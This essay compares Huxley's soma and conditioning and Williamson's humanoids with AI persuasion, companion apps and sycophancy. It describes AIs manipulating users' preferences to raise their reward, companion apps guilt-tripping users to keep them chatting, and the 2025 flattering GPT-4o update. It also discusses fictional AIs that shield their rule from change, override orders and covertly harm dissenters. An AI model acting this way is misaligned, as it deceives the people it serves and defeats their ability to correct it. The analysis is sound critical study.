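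Huxley concluded gloomily that he saw no good reason why a thoroughly scientific dictatorship should ever fall, but another of his chapters offers one. There he insisted that people differ enormously from birth in body and temperament, that no culture can erase these differences, and that psychologists such as B. F. Skinner were wrong to treat them as negligible. If he is right, the same message whispered to eighty sleeping children will influence some more than others. The World State avoids this problem by manufacturing identical children, but a ruler who couldn't do that would have to vary the message.

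### When satisfaction is the score

AI systems can do that, and fairly simple mathematics shows why one might drift into it without being asked.

Suppose that an AI looks after one woman for ten periods, and that its designers train it to make her total reported satisfaction as high as possible. Write θₜ for her tastes in period t and aₜ for what the AI does in that period. She rates each action by the tastes she has at the time, and the rating is R(aₜ, θₜ). The AI chooses its actions to maximise

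R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + … + R(a₁₀, θ₁₀)

If her tastes never change, the AI can raise this total only by serving her better. But if θₜ₊₁ depends partly on aₜ, it can also raise the total by changing her tastes.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked this problem out in detail in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the standard model of step-by-step decision-making, in which an agent's actions change the state of the world, and let those actions also change the person's tastes, beliefs and moods. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly maximise a sum like the one above, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

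Suppose the woman likes difficult novels and rates each period from 0 to 10. If the AI keeps finding her good ones, she rates every period 5. The AI could instead spend two periods persuading her to prefer easy comfort. She finds the persuasion irritating and rates those periods 2. The AI then gives her comfort for the next eight periods, and she rates each of them 9. Before the persuasion, she would have rated them 3.

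| What the AI does | Total by her tastes at the time | Total by her original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies what she already wants | 10 × 5 = 50 | 50 |
| Persuades her for two periods, then supplies comfort | 2 × 2 + 8 × 9 = 76 | 2 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 28 |

An AI that maximises reported satisfaction will persuade her. Nobody has falsified anything, and by her own present judgement she really is more satisfied. The 28 reflects her judgement when she still liked difficult novels, and by the third period nobody can consult that earlier self.

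Persuasion lowers the AI's score at first, so it is worthwhile only if the AI plans far enough ahead. Over three periods it would score 13, against 15 for supplying the novels, but over four it would score 22 against 20. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified case with two possible sets of tastes and no way back from the new set to the old. If the average rating after the change is higher than the best average possible without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. In their example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each of the rest +100, so the AI comes out ahead from the third step onwards.

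This result gives the best strategy under assumed numbers. It does not show that any existing app follows that strategy, and a system that is rewarded only for the next click may never learn it. Huxley's planners do follow it, but their problem is simpler than the AI's because their subjects have almost no original tastes to overcome. The Delta infants, for example, like roses only for about as long as it takes them to crawl across the floor.

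### Repairing the score

If the AI goes by the person's original tastes, supplying the novels in the example is worth 50 and persuasion 28, so it doesn't try to change her tastes. But Carroll and colleagues show that this rule can trap people. Their character Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot when he endorses his own unhealthy habits of thought, and a chatbot that went by his views at that time would keep encouraging those habits after he would otherwise have begun to doubt them. Another character, Derek, has always dreamed of being a poet. An AI that went by his ambition would push him into a poet's life and keep him there, although he would hate it.

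Judging by the person's final tastes is worse, because her earlier objections then count for nothing and the AI may use any means to give her those tastes. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, comes close to this. That would help explain why chatbots flatter people.

Making the AI short-sighted does not solve the problem either, since some manipulation works immediately. Clickbait gets the next click even if it puts readers off in the long run. The most cautious rule that Carroll and colleagues consider allows the AI to act only if every version of the person, before and after the change, would prefer the result to the AI's doing nothing. In Bob's case, that leaves only doing nothing. They compare eight ways of scoring and find serious faults in each. They take some comfort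 in how people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved any of this.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "bounded influence", which would cap how far and how fast an AI system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.

It matters which kind of cap a regulator picks, because the two have different effects in the example of the woman with the novels. Her rating of comfort rose by three points for each period of persuasion. If a speed limit holds the rise to one point, the AI's best plan that uses persuasion is to persuade her for four or five periods and then supply comfort. That scores 50, no better than giving her novels all along, but over eleven periods persuasion scores higher again. If a cap on the total change instead keeps her rating of comfort from ever rising above 5, persuasion never scores higher than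 novels, however far ahead the AI plans.

Both caps need an estimate of how her tastes would have developed without the AI. This baseline is hard to establish if she and all her friends have used the AI for years.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the opposite danger, that assistants that aim at users' past preferences could hold a whole society to values it would otherwise have outgrown. A ruler that wanted only stability might need only to leave everybody's wants as they were and keep meeting them.

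### How well AI persuades

The example assumed that an AI could raise a person's rating of comfort from 3 to 9, but there is much less evidence for this than for AI's ability to persuade people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far, with four experiments covering 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a person trying to raise that rating, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

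To give the AI strong human competition, the researchers recruited the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, as well as ordinary online workers. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than the control chat did. The AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.6 more than the tournament's best, and 8.2 more than the ordinary workers.

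Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap, and slowing the AI to human typing speed and message length closed it. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one. The number of claims predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. A persuader's share of false claims was almost unrelated to participants' feeling that it had made things up.

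Huxley's Director wanted words without reason, repeated to a sleeping child. The AI won in roughly the opposite way, by giving a wide-awake adult many reasons in a short time, some of them false.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers, whose firm had collected for the charity for seven years, raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

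None of this is conditioning, though. An opinion about a policy is largely a belief about what would work, so a woman who wants safe streets can change her mind about how to sentence burglars and still want safe streets just as much. Similarly, in the donation experiment, the AI was instructed to give facts about what a gift achieves. Those facts would appeal mainly to people who already cared about children, and quite possibly nobody in the experiment acquired a new desire.

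The changes also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

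The result for the woman with the novels also depends on how quickly the change in her tastes fades. If she went back to her old tastes after one period of comfort, each round would score 2, 2 and 9, a total of 13, while three periods of novels would score 15. Persuading her scores higher only if the change lasts at least two periods.

However, one 14-minute conversation is a poor stand-in for an assistant that someone talks to every day. Huxley's Betas had thirty months of lessons. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the real effects may depend on how often people converse with AI, and they did not test repeated contact over months. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) raises a problem for such a test. People choose what to look at partly because of what they have already seen, so a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies.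 If a user asks for comfort every evening for a year, that does not prove that they wanted it in the first place.

### Contact without a hatchery

An AI ruler would lack the World State's bottles and electric floor, but it could talk privately with nearly everybody. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. The Hatchery makes ninety-six people alike so that one lesson will suit them all, but a chatbot can tailor its lessons to each person. This is close to the science of human differences that Huxley asked for in 1946, though he wanted it for assigning jobs. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalised models but concedes that a model that knew a user's values and weak spots could steer her wishes towards its own ends while appearing to serve them, which it calls "preference laundering".

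A ruling AI would have most reason to change people's wants when it could not or would not meet them. If it can supply whatever people ask for, and they already rate their lives at 9, it gains nothing by persuading them to want something else. But it could give the vote back to the woman who wants it only by giving up some of its power, so it would lose less by talking her out of wanting it.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for various groups of human persuaders. But the participants had volunteered to talk, and a woman who distrusts her ruler can refuse. So preference shaping does not yet carry over to rule by AI, because it would not control people who resist.

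Dependence could change that. If the same assistant paid her wages and booked her doctor's appointments, she would have to talk to it whatever she thought of it. Her daughter would be easier to condition, because she would have talked to the assistant since before she could read and would have no earlier tastes to defend. A ruler that could wait a generation might therefore get much of what the Hatchery gets with electric shocks. If Huxley was right about inborn differences, some children would still grow up not fitting in.

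Huxley also doubted that the law could rescue a captured mind. Courts can order a jailer to produce a prisoner's body, but he thought there could never be an equivalent writ for the mind, because the victim believes she is free and does not complain. He wanted laws to prevent the capture instead, such as a ban on officials giving sleep-lessons to captive audiences. An inspector might now do slightly better than he expected. Where nobody can observe preferences directly, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing the choices people make in the same fixed situation. The inspector could offer the woman the same difficult novel every January and see whether she still took it. That would reveal a drift in her preferences even if she had no complaint, unless the inspector had talked to the same assistant all year and drifted too.

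## Relief on demand: soma, the feelies and AI companions

Conditioning in the World State does not prevent every bad mood. In a changing room, Bernard Marx overhears two men discussing Lenina Crowne, a woman he likes, as if she were a piece of meat, and he wants to hit them in the face. One of the men, Henry Foster, notices that Bernard looks glum, claps him on the shoulder and tells him that he needs a gramme of soma.

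Soma is a state-issued drug that removes distress on demand. Bernard has a fair complaint about how the men around him treat women. In another society he might brood on it, find somebody who agreed and start an argument. A gramme of soma would make him stop minding, so he would never make the complaint, and nobody would have to answer it or punish him for it.

Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe, tells a group of students that strong feeling builds up in the time between wanting something and getting it, so the state shortens that time as much as it can. When he asks whether any of them has ever had to wait long for something, one boy admits that he once waited nearly four weeks for a girl, and that it was horrible. Soma is for the cases where the state can't shorten the wait. The government paid two thousand pharmacologists and biochemists to find it, and six years later it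 was in commercial production.

### The ration, the overdose and the riot

John, the visitor from the reservation, first sees the soma ration at a television factory in Brentford. Hundreds of workers are queuing for the train home, and the booking clerk gives each of them a ticket and a small pillbox containing four half-gramme tablets, or six on Saturdays.

The workers get their soma just before their free time, and Mond later explains why that time is a worry. The state once put the whole of Ireland on a four-hour day, which caused unrest and a large rise in soma consumption. The government went back to longer hours and left thousands of labour-saving inventions unused. The Irish figures also show that soma lets the rulers measure unhappiness, which people ruled by fear would hide.

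John's mother, Linda, is a Beta who spent years stranded on the reservation, where the local drugs made her sick and ashamed. When she comes back to London, fat and with bad teeth, nobody wants to see her. She stays in bed with the television on and takes up to twenty grammes of soma a day, ten times a factory worker's weekday ration. Her doctor expects the drug to paralyse her breathing within a month or two.

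John objects that soma is shortening Linda's life. The doctor replies that in another sense the drug is lengthening her life, because each soma holiday is a bit of eternity. He adds that you can't let people go off into eternity if they have serious work to do, but Linda hasn't any. Other people find it convenient to have her out of the way, so the drug relieves them too.

Soma causes no hangover, but Huxley writes that the morning after is still disagreeable compared with a soma holiday, so Linda takes the drug continuously. In the hospital, John holds her hand and tries to get her to recognise him, but she smiles and calls him by her old lover's name. When he shakes her, she recognises him for a moment, then chokes and dies.

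On his way out, John walks into 162 Delta hospital workers queuing for their soma ration. When they jostle, the official in charge threatens to stop the distribution, and they quiet down at once. John shouts that the tablets are poison and starts throwing them out of the window. The Deltas attack him to protect their supply of the drug that pacifies them.

Police in gas masks pump soma vapour into the air and switch on a recording, Synthetic Anti-Riot Speech Number Two (Medium Strength). A tender voice asks why they aren't all being happy and good together. Two minutes later the Deltas are kissing one another in tears, and the hospital hands out fresh tablets. John has always refused soma, but he can't avoid breathing the vapour, and he is almost crying too.

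### The feelies, sex and shopping

Soma relieves distress that the state's other pleasures fail to prevent. Those pleasures include the feelies, films whose audience can feel what the actors feel by holding metal knobs on their seats. Lenina takes John to one about a man who loses his conditioning after a blow to the head, falls in love with one woman and kidnaps her. Three handsome Alphas rescue her, and the film ends happily with her becoming the mistress of all three. It entertains its six thousand viewers with a lot of kissing while teaching them that loving only one person is a symptom of brain damage.

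The film leaves Lenina wanting John. Almost any other man would have gone home with her, but John, who also wants her, says good night and goes to read *Othello*. She cries, then takes one and a half grammes of soma because two might make her late for work.

Sex is easy to get in London, and refusing it is bad manners. Lenina tells her friend Fanny that she hasn't felt keen on promiscuity lately, and Fanny replies sympathetically that one has to make the effort. Mond says the state takes the greatest care to prevent people from loving anyone too much. Somebody who loved one person would have something to fight for, and would suffer if she lost it.

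The state also needs people to keep buying things, or the factories would stop. It first passed a law requiring everyone to consume a certain amount each year. Many people refused and went back to nature, and the state machine-gunned eight hundred of them at Golders Green. The Controllers eventually decided that force was no good, and now voices in the nurseries whisper that "ending is better than mending". In case people miss danger, everyone has a compulsory monthly treatment that floods the body with adrenalin, giving them the benefits of fear and rage with nothing to be afraid of or angry about.

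### What the drug has to do

Soma would control far fewer people if it were a slightly worse drug:

- It has to be cheap, because every worker gets some every day.
- It has to work quickly, before an upset person starts comparing notes with somebody else.
- It has to work every time, since anyone it failed would still have his grievance and plenty of spare time to spread it.
- It can't leave a hangover, because people have to work the next morning and might learn to avoid it.
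- The ruler has to be the only supplier. Otherwise the official's threat to stop the distribution would just send the Deltas to a dealer.

In *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley called the soma habit "a political institution" and insurance against unrest and subversive ideas. He thought no single drug would ever do everything soma did, but that by 1958 there were fairly good substitutes for each of its effects. Miltown and other tranquillisers calmed people, LSD gave them visions, and a new drug, iproniazid, lifted depression. Soma also made people more suggestible, which helps explain why the police at the hospital in the novel play a speech while they spray it. Huxley thought existing drugs such as pentothal could do this too, though less well and with more harm to the body.

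Huxley expected that a dictator would not have to force anyone to take these drugs and could probably just make them available. American doctors were already writing 48 million prescriptions a year for tranquillisers, and patients refilled most of them. The dictator could tell pharmacists to push stimulants in a crisis and tranquillisers in quieter times.

Huxley's pharmacology is outdated. Doctors found that Miltown could cause dependence, and manufacturers withdrew iproniazid because it damaged the liver. The prescription figures show that people want relief, but they are weak evidence that drugs make people politically compliant. Someone who takes a pill to get through a difficult meeting may dislike the government just as much afterwards. Huxley is more convincing when he says that we sometimes ought to be tense. A tenant whose landlord is cheating her is worse off calm than angry, at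 least if anger would have made her read the lease.

### Marcuse and the happy consumer

The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse thought that rich democracies could do this without a drug. *One-Dimensional Man* (Marcuse, 1964) begins by describing "a comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom". He argued that people accept the system because it provides the goods they want, and that opposing it comes to look irrational.

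Marcuse's chapter on culture explains how satisfaction could disarm people. He argues that older literature was full of characters who did not fit the world of business, such as rebel poets, adulteresses and outcasts, and that they kept alive the idea that life could be different. Flaubert's Madame Bovary, for example, is miserable in a provincial town and kills herself. She had no psychoanalyst, and she would have rejected one as part of the town that was destroying her. Marcuse thinks a modern society would treat her, and would sell her story in the drugstore as one more comfort rather than ban it. He grants that it is good for almost everyone to have access to the fine arts, but thinks the arts lose their power as social criticism in the process.

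Marcuse makes a similar argument about sex. Freud had called it sublimation when people turn blocked desires into something else, such as art. Marcuse thought modern society was reversing this, and called the result "repressive desublimation". People get more sexual freedom, in forms that suit the market, and lose the frustration that once made them feel something was wrong. Lenina would be a good example, since she has as many lovers as she likes and never thinks to want a different society.

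The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre raised a serious objection to this in *On Marcuse* (1969), an essay in The New York Review of Books. If society has moulded most people so thoroughly that they can't feel their true needs, a minority that includes Marcuse has to speak for them. John is in the same position at the hospital, where he tells the Deltas, "I'll make you be free whether you want to or not."

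Marcuse answered that people must ultimately judge their own needs, but only once they are free to do so. Somebody else must still decide when they are free. The university occupations of 1968 also count against his claim that satisfying people's desires keeps them from rebelling. The students came from one of the richest and most sexually free generations in history, and many of them admired Marcuse.

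MacIntyre's objection matters much less, though, if the people using these comforts say they are unhappy, because nobody then has to speak for them. Researchers have begun to ask users of AI companions how they feel.

### Whether companions make people content

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner. It already has some of soma's qualities, since it costs little or nothing and answers within seconds at any hour. It is much less clear whether, like soma, it brings relief every time and without aftereffects.

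In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI, describe a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and more likely to use it in problematic ways, and they socialised less with other people.

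This doesn't show that heavy use made them lonely, because the researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot, and lonely people may well talk to it more. The effects of what they did assign were small and mixed. Voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less dependent. Among heavy users, those assigned impersonal topics were more dependent, so people can apparently come to rely on a chatbot without confiding in it.

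The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did include one. For three weeks, 183 people either chatted daily with Replika, a popular companion app, or played word games. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. A review of the field, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. The trial is good evidence that a few minutes a day with a companion does little harm to people who use one because a researcher asked them to, but it is weaker evidence about people who choose a companion and talk to it for hours.

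*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and then surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, which the researchers trace to users having less contact with other people. But only 439 people answered the second survey, and the researchers' statistical adjustments cannot fully reveal what happened to the other 743. About a quarter of those who answered (108) had stopped using chatbots, whereas Londoners in the novel do not give up soma.

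The best current evidence gives no sign that heavy users become content, and some sign that they become lonelier. This is a bit like Linda's dependence on soma, but without a drug. The comfort may take up time that would have gone to other people, and seeing less of them may make a user want the comfort more. This explanation is still uncertain because nobody has randomly assigned people to a year of heavy use, which would be hard to justify.

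Companion apps also differ from soma in that their suppliers often try to prolong use, whereas the World State rations soma because it needs people at work in the morning. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye. The companions made users feel guilty, hinted at what they would miss or pretended to hold them back physically, and these tactics kept people talking for longer. A ruler who still needed workers would have to give out companionship more carefully than these companies do. But the doctor lets Linda have as much soma as she likes because she has no work to do, and if AI did the work, that reason would apply to nearly everybody.

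### Flattery

Chatbots also comfort people by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI that either flattered them or didn't. On the researchers' rating scale, those who were flattered were about one point surer that they had been right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher, trusted the AI more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

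Mond praises soma for calming anger and reconciling people to their enemies, whereas the flattering AI left people less willing to make up. If the quarrel is with a sister, this is sad, and it may leave the user more dependent on the AI. But if the quarrel is with the government, a ruler would hardly want an assistant that told people they were right to be furious. A ruling AI would have to flatter people selectively, taking their side in family quarrels but calming their anger about things like taxes.

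OpenAI produced a flattering chatbot without meaning to. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025) that the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The usual tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

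Most people who tried the update liked it, roughly as the flattery experiments would suggest. A company that trains its models on users' approval can therefore end up selling something like soma without anyone deciding to. Taking it away can also be unpopular. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, long after the flattering update was gone, so many users protested that the company restored the model for paying customers within days. Some of the protesters wrote as if they had lost a friend.

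### Who holds the supply

The Deltas depend on one supplier for soma, while users of AI companions in 2026 can choose among many competing companies. A government could change that by regulating all the companies at once. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents as the date approached.

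China's internet regulator had published a draft of these rules in December 2025. The draft barred companies from designing companions to replace users' social lives, control their minds or make them addicted. Companies would have to remind people that they were talking to an AI, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and let them leave without obstruction. A human would have to take over if a user talked about suicide. These requirements address much of what the studies and the audit found. But the draft also banned content that harmed national security, so the government would protect users from manipulation while also deciding what their companions could tell them about the government.

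An AI that ruled a society could go further and supply all the companions itself. It would have good reason to if comforting people were easier than giving them what they were upset about. It also wouldn't be limited to conversation, and might develop better drugs than the drug companies of the 1950s did. But on present evidence, AI companions are much less effective than soma at making people content, and they have no equivalent of the vapour, so the woman who wants her vote back can close the app.

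That does not mean she would get her vote, because she needs other people to want theirs too. If she called a meeting, most of her neighbours might stay at home with their AI companions. They might well be lonelier than they were a year before and still not come.

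## Protection: Williamson's robots forbid whatever might hurt

The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" try to prevent things from going wrong, whereas soma stops people minding when they do. The robots are patient, polite and never angry, but their precautions soon leave the hero unable to open his own bathroom door.

Williamson calls these robots humanoids. They are identical, and a single machine brain, the Central, controls them from the planet Wing IV. Their motto, to serve and obey and guard men from harm, is also their one rule, the Prime Directive.

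### A free trial with no end

Underhill sells androids, robots clumsier than the humanoids, and he owes the bank money. In the opening pages of the Astounding Science Fiction version, a humanoid hands him a booklet of before-and-after pictures in which a woman toils at a stove or a typewriter, then relaxes while a humanoid does the work. The next morning another humanoid brings a legal form to his office and asks him to sign over his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. It explains that this is the most efficient way to wind up private businesses, but he refuses.

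Refusing does Underhill little good. One of his salesmen quits because his new humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. A customer who has seen a humanoid wants a refund on her android, although it does everything the guarantee promised. The humanoids deposit a large sum at the bank, which then cuts off Underhill's credit. When he tries selling toys instead, the humanoids give toys away. A very rich competitor could have done everything they have done so far.

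Meanwhile the humanoids take over people's jobs. They drive the delivery truck, serve at the drugstore, direct traffic and staff the bank's desks. One tells Underhill that it is helping the police only temporarily, since nobody will need police once humanoids supervise everyone. The judges and lawyers have humanoid assistants, so his bankruptcy takes only a few days.

While Underhill was out, his wife Aurora accepted a free trial at home. When he orders the humanoid to leave, it answers that it can't unless she asks it to. This implies that Aurora can end the trial, but when she later asks in tears whether they can ever get rid of the humanoids, the one at Underhill's elbow replies that its function is to serve all men forever. Underhill never signs the form, so his family of four has consented only to the free trial, which Aurora alone accepted before anybody knew what the service would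 forbid.

The humanoids give reasons for their bans, and most of the reasons are true. Stoves are hot, wooden blocks can splinter, and being overweight shortens life. Aurora loses her kitchen, her sewing needles, her sweets, and her novels, which deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations. Her son Frank loses his football, pocketknife and skates. They keep Underhill from working the taps in case he tries to drown himself. Sledge, the old man who rents the apartment over the garage, has seen similar bans on another planet, where the humanoids banned most active sports and all laboratory science, rationed alcohol and supervised sex.

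The daughter, Gay, wants to be a great violinist, and the humanoids give her excellent lessons. They don't forbid her to play, but she gives up because she will never play as well as her teachers do. People still play chess although computers beat them, which suggests that Williamson may have been too gloomy about this. A more cheerful outlook would not have helped Aurora, though, because the humanoids had taken her needles away.

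### What the Prime Directive puts first

"Obey" and "guard from harm" conflict when somebody wants to do something risky. Underhill asks for door knobs, and the humanoid tells him that human beings don't need to open doors. The humanoids put guarding first and obey only requests that don't make anyone less safe, such as a request for dinner.

Sledge turns out to have invented the humanoids and built in an exemption for himself. They may not touch him, enter the place where he is or interfere with him unless he asks. He and Underhill use this protection to build a weapon that should destroy the Central from a hundred light-years away. Near the end, the weapon fails, and a humanoid breaks down the door, disables it and explains that Sledge's freedom ranks below the Prime Directive.

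Sledge then collapses, and the humanoid stands still. The threat to the Directive is over, so the exemption applies again and it may not help him. Underhill tells it to fetch a doctor, and it doesn't move. He tells it to call the doctor for *him*, and it agrees at once. In a few minutes the humanoids have shown what they put first:

1. Protecting the Prime Directive
2. Respecting Sledge's exemption
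3. Guarding people from harm
4. Obeying orders

The Directive does not mention protecting the Directive from change. But a machine whose goal is to guard people forever has a reason to protect it, because the machine would guard people less if somebody changed it. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any capable system with a goal would have a similar reason to keep that goal unchanged.

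The humanoids also have an answer to every objection. One tells Underhill that his attempt to break the Prime Directive proves he can't tell good from evil. By this reasoning, anyone who opposes the rule is unfit to criticise it.

The robots knew about Sledge's weapon all along and let him finish it because they wanted the technology. They were running short of heavy metals for their power plants, and his device gets energy from light atoms instead. With it, they can serve men "on every world of every star". Bales had this sort of limitless goal in mind.

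### The lock that kept out its maker

Sledge had good reasons for making the rule so hard to change. As a young physicist on Wing IV, he discovered a new force and published the mathematics without seeing that it could be used as a weapon. Other countries did see it. A laboratory accident abroad probably started the war, when the country where it happened blamed an enemy for the explosion and retaliated. The war left the planet in ruins within a year.

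Sledge decided to build robots that would clear the rubble and that nobody could use for war or crime. Politicians and soldiers wanted robots without such limits so they could loot other planets, and Sledge had to flee to an island continent where everyone was dead. He thought the worst fault of earlier robots was that people could tamper with them, so he built the Central to protect its own rule from everybody.

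Years later a man crossed burning lava fields to kill Sledge. The humanoids seized the man and operated on his brain, and afterward he liked them. The man's hatred puzzled Sledge, so he toured the planet and found people sitting idle in beautiful houses. He went back to change the rule, but the humanoids overpowered him and told him he had become as dangerous as any other man.

Sledge locked the rule against all changes because he assumed that anybody who wanted to change it would want to make it worse. That was true of the soldiers, but a few years later Sledge himself wanted to fix it. Still, letting only Sledge change the rule would have been dangerous too, since a general could have forced him to do it at gunpoint.

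Many countries deal with this problem by letting a large majority amend the constitution, slowly and in public. This stops one ambitious general from changing it but lets a population that has changed its mind do so. Sledge could hardly have held a vote on an empty continent, but he could have provided for a later one. By the time he wanted a change it was too late, and each attempt made the next one harder. For example, the humanoids studied the screen that had hidden the assassin, and what they learned helped them shield the Central against Sledge's weapon.

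### The crib

Williamson explained the origins of "With Folded Hands" to the critic Larry McCaffery in the mid-1980s, in conversations published as *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991). He wrote it just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people wonder what else well-meant inventions might lead to. He also had an unfinished story about an astronaut whose robot companion could stand gravity, heat and radiation that would hurt a man, which made him think about the many ways people are inferior to machines. His notes for "With Folded Hands" gave its theme as a perfect machine that would prove perfectly destructive.

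Much later he noticed a more personal source. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Mexico, in a house with a mud floor and curtains for doors. His mother feared scorpions, mountain lions, kidnappers and the bulls that fought outside. His father built a crib, and his mother kept him in it after he needed to be crawling. He felt trapped by people he "couldn't hate because I loved them", and the experience left him with a lasting distrust of benevolent protection.

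Williamson's mother was right to worry about scorpions, and the crib was probably a good idea for a few months, but he complained that she used it too long. The humanoids, like Tocqueville's tutelary power, never treat people as adults.

Williamson did not object to all protection. He told McCaffery that total freedom could be as destructive as total control. He also agreed when McCaffery listed seat belts among the protections that can become constrictive. That seems a weak example, because a seat-belt law restricts drivers very little and the parliament that passed it can repeal it, while the humanoids don't let people drive at all and nobody can end their rule.

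### Campbell's rescue and Asimov's Machines

John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, wanted writers to ask how new inventions would change everyday behaviour, as Moskowitz explains in *Doorway Into Time* (1965), an anthology that reprints "With Folded Hands". Campbell bought the story as it stood. For the novel that followed, he suggested that Williamson look into Joseph Rhine, a Duke University researcher who believed he had evidence of psychic powers. People would use such powers to defeat the humanoids.

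Rhine's books half persuaded Williamson for a few days. But he had planned roughly the opposite ending, in which the humanoids would learn the powers themselves and use them to brainwash everybody. The last scene would have come from the viewpoint of people who wrongly thought they were happy.

In *The Humanoids* (Williamson, 1949), the humanoids arrive on a planet that is close to war with its neighbours and offer to abolish war. Their agents have been preparing for ten years, and the humanoids want the spaceports opened immediately. During the negotiations, one humanoid moves a glass and pitcher of water out of reach of the chief of staff, who is upset.

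Clay Forester, a physicist, joins a band of psychic rebels, but they lose. He discovers that he can't use his new powers to destroy anything. The humanoids alter his mind, and when he wakes thirty years later, he no longer objects to them.

Williamson saw about fifty newspaper reviews and said that no two reviewers read the ending the same way. The ending is hard to interpret because Forester approves of the humanoids, but if they have altered his mind, his approval isn't evidence that they were right. Campbell's rescue would have avoided this problem, but only by giving the characters a power that no reader has.

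Isaac Asimov described a much gentler takeover in "The Evitable Conflict", which *Astounding* published in June 1950. In the story, four huge computers called Machines each run the economy of a quarter of the world. They obey Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. When small errors appear in production, Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects that an anti-Machine movement called the Society for Humanity is disobeying the Machines' instructions, and he wants to suppress it.

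Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, tells him not to bother. The Machines already allow for the disobedience, and their deliberate errors slightly harm people and firms connected with the Society, so that its members lose influence. The Machines have extended the First Law from a single person to humanity as a whole, and since humanity needs the Machines, they protect themselves. They keep this secret because people would be hurt and angry to know.

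Most readers would much rather live under Asimov's Machines, which leave people their kitchens, skates and violins. But the Machines have the same reason as the humanoids to protect their position. They are also harder to resist, because hardly anybody knows there is anything to resist, whereas Underhill knows that the humanoids took his door knobs.

Calvin argues that nothing important has been lost, because humanity never controlled its future and was always at the mercy of economic forces, wars and the weather. She is right that people had little control over the Great Depression. But unlike a depression, the Machines identify people who threaten their control and arrange for them to lose their jobs. People have learned to make depressions milder, but they could not weaken the Machines' control in the same way.

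### How a narrow aim crowds out everything else

The humanoids' behaviour follows from fairly simple arithmetic. Suppose cooking gives Aurora 20 units of satisfaction a year and causes her 1 unit of harm through cuts and burns. An AI that tries to increase her overall wellbeing will leave the stove alone, but one that tries only to reduce harm will remove it. The second AI leaves the 20 units out of its calculation, even though it doesn't dislike her enjoyment.

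Adding freedom to the rule might not help. If safety always comes first, and freedom counts only when two options are equally safe, the robots still take away the stove, because removing it is always a little safer. Sledge's exemption failed because he had ranked it below the Directive. Freedom protects Aurora only if enough of it can outweigh some amount of safety, and somebody then has to decide how much is enough.

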